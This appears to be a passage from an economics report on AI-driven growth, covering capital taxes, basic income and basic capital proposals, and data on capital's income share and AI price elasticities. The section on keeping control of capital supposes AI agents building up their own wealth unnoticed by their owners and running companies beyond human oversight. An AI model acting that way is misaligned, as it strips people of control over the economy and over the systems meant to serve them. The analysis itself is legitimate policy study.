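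In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. They still object that it would leave ownership, and therefore political power, concentrated. A progressive consumption tax could address this, but the rich might postpone their spending in the hope that a later government would lower the rate.

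A consumption tax would also fail if AI systems used a growing part of output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4 percent.

Some proposals would tax the use of AI models, for example by charging for each token. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that such a tax would eventually raise little, because AI software would become cheap and most income would go to the owners of computers and robots. Governments could instead sell permits to build that equipment, and owners would find the permit charge harder to evade.

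Taxing wealth can be difficult even where most voters lean left. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that 52 percent of California voters rejected a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth in November 2026. They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. Opponents outspent supporters by ten to one and warned that billionaires would leave. The same voters extended a higher tax on large incomes, so they were not against taxing the rich in general. The result is weak evidence of how voters would view an international tax, which would be much harder to escape by moving.

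### Whether people would keep control of capital

All these taxes work only if people still own the capital, or at least if governments can still tax it. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership would last. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats dominated politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. They still lost their position within one or two centuries, because most growth came from factories and railways that other people built.

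No fund covers all new companies, so investors today might not avoid the same fate even by buying a little of everything. Their losses would also compound. If newcomers capture 1 percent of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds, and if newcomers capture half, it drops below 1 percent after seven. Beren expects AI agents to be the newcomers, and thinks people could become much richer in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

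One weakness of the comparison with the aristocracy is that industrialists could own what they built, while an AI agent that belongs to a company earns money for the company's shareholders. The agent could build up its own wealth only if the law allowed this or its owners lost track of what it was doing. Beren concedes that companies have little direct reason to create independent agents, but worries that competition will lead them to give agents more and more autonomy.

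Beren argues that people could lose control of companies even if AI owned nothing. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. If AI systems ran companies faster than people could follow, people might remain the legal owners but make few of the decisions. Zvi adds that Trammell and Patel assume property rights would survive and governments could still collect taxes. *Redistributive Policies* finds that incomes could become more equal among people as AI systems took over most of the capital, so measures of inequality might not reveal the problem.

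### Sharing income or sharing ownership

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes the main proposals for redistribution by how much control they give people over capital.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, within the law |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a public fund | The state, as a shareholder |
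| Universal basic capital | Their own stock and its dividends | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines or buildings of their own | Citizens, who can also shut them down |

Another option, universal basic services, would provide necessities such as food and housing free of charge.

Critics of a basic income fear that governments would stop paying it once they no longer needed their citizens' work. Workers can now strike, and a kill switch for machines would give people similar leverage, though Trammell and Ho acknowledge that installing one in critical infrastructure could be very dangerous. They also think the critics may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, including the elderly and disabled. This is only partly reassuring, since those countries still depend on most other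 citizens' work.

People who received cash could buy stock themselves, so a government needs a reason to give them capital instead. One reason is that many might save too little or invest badly. Another is that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone, for example if a few people controlled large numbers of autonomous drones. A public fund could also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals and buy shares in private companies that individuals can't invest in.

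If the economy grew by 10 percent a year, a fixed cash payment would lose half its value relative to average income in about seven years. *Redistributive Policies* therefore recommends linking a basic income to total capital income. Universal basic capital would grow with the economy automatically, but only if people could not sell their holdings. Otherwise, ownership would become concentrated again.

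Beren's doubts about shareholders apply especially to universal basic capital, because millions of small owners would struggle to supervise companies run by AI systems. A sovereign wealth fund could cast all their votes together, but citizens would then have to keep control of the government that managed the fund.

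## What the data show by late 2026

How soon governments might need such policies depends on whether AI has begun to change growth and income shares. In 2021 William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed six tests for whether the economy was approaching what he called an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He concluded that it was not near.

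### Nordhaus's tests and Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has built a tracker based on three of these six tests and updates it every month (*Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? |
|---|---|
| Capital is a gross substitute for labour | No: current and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
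| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| The ratio of capital to output rises | No: the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes official statistics | No: regularly updated estimates are hard to find |

The ratio of capital to output is ambiguous because it may rise at first, as firms build many machines before automation raises output much. It would fall later if capital drives growth, because each machine would produce more and more. The lab adds several measures, including output growth, energy use and real interest rates. Interest rates should rise before growth accelerates because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save.

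For each of its 12 indicators, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how large the swings around the trend are and how long they last. It then simulates thousands of possible recent values, assuming the trend went flat in 2010. The lab counts an indicator as strong evidence of a transformation if its average over the past year is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th, contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise. The lab also rescales shares so that changes near 100 percent count for more, with a rise from 90 to 95 percent counting as much as one from 50 to 68.

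These are the readings of 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
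| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral |
| Energy consumption | Neutral |

The lab describes capital's share as continuing its historical upward trend, and the method counts that continuation as evidence, so the strong reading does not mean that the share has started to rise faster. A share that had risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If its usual swings were about 1.5 points, the reading would be strong even though the trend did not change when AI arrived. The same applies to software and research, the other indicator with a strong reading.

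Six of the 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker have reached "mild" or "strong". If every trend had gone flat in 2010, two or three would still have done so by chance. But several of the six measure closely related things, and at least two reached those levels because of trends that began long before generative AI. The interest-rate indicator moved from neutral in June, when the tracker launched, to mild in July, but heavy borrowing to build data centres would also raise rates, whether or not growth follows.

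Capital-driven growth would raise both output growth and capital's share, but output growth remains around its historical average. Older explanations for the decline in labour's share, such as market power, fit a rising capital share without faster growth at least as well as capital-driven growth does. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

### Labour in the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the share of spending on a good that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. For example, a company sells a laptop for $100, of which $20 goes to wages, $30 to its owners and $50 to parts. Of the $50 spent on parts, $30 goes to wages along the supply chain and $20 to owners. Capital receives 60 percent of the value added by the laptop company ($30 of $50), but its network-adjusted share is 50 percent ($50 of $100).

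If robots took over all the work at the laptop company and its owners kept the saved wages, the network-adjusted capital share would rise to 70 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if nobody in the supply chain earned a wage, including the people who mine the metals and build the robots. Machines could then make more machines without human help, which is the condition for capital-driven growth.

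In the interview with Patel, Trammell said the figure for computers and electronics made in the United States was around 50 percent and very stable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds it flat or slightly falling. The highest figure for any industry is also flat, and below its peak earlier this century.

Electronics matters more here than most industries because it makes the hardware that AI runs on. If half of each dollar spent on that hardware still pays for labour, the stock of computers cannot yet grow without workers. Even if capital were free, the hardware would still cost half as much as it does now unless firms also needed less labour. Labour's share of this spending is also a useful check on the overall capital share, which can rise because profits have risen or because statisticians have reclassified software.

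The network-adjusted share could stay near 50 percent while machines took over most of the work, then rise steeply as the last tasks were automated. Workers in the task model similarly kept two thirds of income with 99.9 percent of tasks automated. A flat share is good evidence that labour is still essential, but it does not show that automation has stalled, and it might give little warning of a change.

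Trammell adds that even a reading of 100 percent in some industries would not show what happens to capital's share of total income, because consumers might shift their spending to services performed by humans.

### Four decades of cheaper computing

Computers are the closest precedent for AI. Jones shows that information technology's share of US value added stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, even as the number of transistors multiplied enormously, and takes this as a sign of weak links. Trammell offers what he calls a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In his version, the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it.

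The data are consistent with computing and other inputs being gross complements, but only barely. At Trammell's rate of price decline, computing would have become about 40,000 times cheaper between 2000 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti found that computing equipment's share of private business income fell from 4.3 to 3 percent. If computing's uses had stayed the same, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.96 would be enough to explain that fall. With a σ of 0.5, the share would have dropped to about 0.02 percent.

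A σ of 0.5 is therefore possible only if new uses, such as smartphones and online video, offset nearly all the decline in spending that falling prices would otherwise have caused. Jones and Tonetti's model has such a mechanism, because computers keep taking over new tasks. But the record is consistent with either a low σ and many new uses or a σ close to 1 and few new uses.

### Spending on AI and its price

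AI has followed a different path so far, as spending has risen quickly while prices have fallen sharply. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate both for the United States. To estimate spending, they calculate how many hours of chip time the electricity used by data centres could power, then multiply by the rental price of each type of chip. By this measure, spending on AI computing grew from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, still less than 1 percent of US output.

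One calculation of growth in AI output uses the price of the cheapest model available at each level of performance. At a given level, the price per token falls by about 97 percent a year. Because models also write longer answers than they used to, the price of a comparable answer falls by about 94 percent a year. For the half of computing assumed to go to research and training, the calculation uses an estimate that better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can achieve each year. This implies that AI output grew 23.7-fold in 2025, while spending grew 2.42-fold.

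The price of a unit of AI output must then have fallen by about 90 percent, to 1/9.8 of its earlier level. If the lower price caused all of the growth in output, the elasticity of demand is

ln(23.7) / ln(9.8) ≈ 1.4

If an input is a small part of firms' costs and its uses stay the same, this elasticity is close to the σ between that input and the others. A value of 1.4 would therefore make AI a gross substitute for the other inputs.

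But the uses of AI changed in 2025. Models became able to do work that earlier ones could not do at any price, such as long programming tasks, so customers would have bought more even if prices had not changed. If the true elasticity is 0.5, the lower price alone would have raised output 3.1-fold and cut spending by 68 percent. New uses would then have had to multiply demand by about 7.6 to produce the growth that Korinek and McKelvey found. That is a large increase for one year, but not impossible for a product this new.

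The figure of 1.4 is an unreliable guide to σ for two other reasons. About half of the computing went to research and training, and spending on these depends on what AI companies expect to sell later as well as on what customers want now. Firms also take years to reorganise around a new technology, which would make the long-run response larger than the one-year response.

The implied elasticity also depends on the choice of price index. Bontadini and colleagues use the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The posted price per token fell by about 25 percent a year. When they divide each price by the model's score on an index of AI capabilities, the annual decline is 38.5 percent, with an error range of 14 to 56 percent. The table shows the elasticity implied by each rate of decline, assuming spending grows 2.42-fold.

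| What the index measures | Yearly fall in price | Implied elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips of a given quality, 2013–2024 (Luduvice and Pinheiro) | 27% | 3.8 |
| Leading models, adjusted by capability score (Bontadini and colleagues) | 38.5% | 2.8 |
| All AI output, 2025 (Korinek and McKelvey) | 90% | 1.4 |

All three elasticities are above 1, as they must be whenever spending rises while the price falls. Their size depends on what counts as a unit of AI. Dividing by a capability score treats a model that scores 150 as only 15 percent more useful than one that scores 130, although the weaker model might be unable to do a customer's job at all. Korinek and McKelvey's index can instead overstate improvements, because it counts better test results as more output even when customers gain little from them. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test results and economic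 value is uncertain.

Chip rental prices are a simpler indicator of demand. Patel pointed out in the interview that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though newer models had overtaken it. This is consistent with the collapse in the price of AI output. If each piece of AI work earns a tenth of what it did, a chip can keep its rental value by doing ten times as much work, and better software has made that possible.

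Older generations of computers lost value quickly as better ones arrived, so the H100's price suggests that new uses for chips are growing faster than the supply. But a temporary shortage of memory, electricity or chip factories would have the same effect. Korinek and McKelvey assume that the rent on each type of chip stays constant, so their spending figures do not include any rise in rents.

They also describe what a lasting change would look like. Customers now compare an AI model's price with the prices of slightly older models, which pushes the price down. If AI could replace people across most of the economy, customers would compare its price with wages instead, and the price might stop falling. The growth in AI output would then show up in ordinary statistics on income and growth, perhaps suddenly.

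### The Cleveland Fed's estimate

In a more formal estimate, published by the Cleveland Fed in August 2026, Luduvice and Pinheiro put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and a bundle of college-educated labour and equipment at 0.89. At that value, if the price of AI halves, AI's income falls by about 7 percent relative to the bundle's, so the two are weak complements.

The estimate uses annual US data from 1963 to 2024. Luduvice and Pinheiro choose the parameter values that best match several features of the economy, including labour's share, the pay of college graduates relative to other workers, and the returns on different kinds of capital. The returns help identify the elasticity for AI. Investors should earn about the same on computers as on buildings after depreciation, so when computers become cheaper, firms buy more of them until the two returns are about equal again. The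 number they buy indicates how quickly the benefit of adding another computer falls.

The main weakness is the data on AI. No long series exists for AI hardware, so Luduvice and Pinheiro use investment in all computers and related equipment, including ordinary office machines. The conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013, and most of the years since then came before generative AI. When they apply these conditions from 1995, 2000 or 2005 instead, the estimate stays between 0.89 and 0.92. This stability supports the result, but it also suggests that the estimate reflects computers in general.

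Their preferred margin of error for the elasticity runs from 0.76 to 0.95, which excludes 1. They got it by re-estimating the model on resampled data with the years kept in order. When they used two standard resampling methods that scramble the order, most runs ended at or near limits they had set in advance. No run produced an elasticity above 1, but every search started below 1, where AI and the bundle are complements.

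The model also assumes that AI affects workers without degrees only indirectly, so the estimate cannot show whether AI replaces them. AI's weight in the bundle is just 2.4 percent, and the model applies the same constant elasticity to today's small stock of AI and to any larger one.

These assumptions limit the simulated effects. Halving the price of AI eventually raises the stock of AI capital by 89 percent but output by only 1 percent. The value of that stock falls by about 5 percent because the increase in quantity does not fully offset the lower price. Luduvice and Pinheiro also simulate wider use of AI by doubling its weight in production instead of halving its price. Output then falls by 1.9 percent because production relies more on an input that is still scarce. In practice, firms could avoid that loss by keeping their old methods until AI was cheap enough.

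### Tracking AI's income and rental price

Bontadini and colleagues propose that statisticians regularly track both the share of income that AI capital earns and the price of renting it. The price can fall under either gross substitution or gross complementarity, so statisticians also need the income share to distinguish them.

Cloud computing makes capital's share of income hard to measure by industry. Suppose an insurer has $10 million left after paying for ordinary supplies. It pays $6 million in wages and $1 million to rent AI, which leaves $3 million for its owners. Statisticians treat the AI fee as another supply, so they record 50 cents of capital income for every dollar of wages. If the insurer owned the same AI, they would record 67 cents. The fee is counted as revenue of the AI company. National income shares may hardly change, but the income from AI appears in the technology industry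 even when the AI does the work of insurance clerks.

In US data from Bontadini and colleagues, which end in 2024, the share of income going to software and related research has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. It has grown only modestly in other industries. Adding back payments for cloud services raises the figure for those other industries appreciably, though the payments also cover ordinary storage and computing.

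They also estimate elasticities from nine industries in the United States and 11 European countries, using data for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. Every elasticity between labour and a type of capital is below 1. For example, when the price of computing equipment and software changes, the elasticity between them and labour is about 0.6. In a simulation where that price falls by 10 percent a year, the income share of computing equipment and software reaches zero within 30 years and labour's share rises.

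The fall to zero is partly an artefact of the simulation, which subtracts a similar number of percentage points each year however small the share has become. The data also end before generative AI and leave out the software industry, which adopted it first. Bontadini and colleagues accept that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which could raise elasticities above 1.

Tracking the two numbers would not measure σ directly, because AI's share can also rise when AI takes over new tasks. For workers, the cause of the rise matters less than where it occurs. If, after statisticians had counted cloud services properly, AI's share grew in insurance, retail and transport, AI would be taking income from labour well beyond the companies that build it. In the data to 2024, that spread is still modest.
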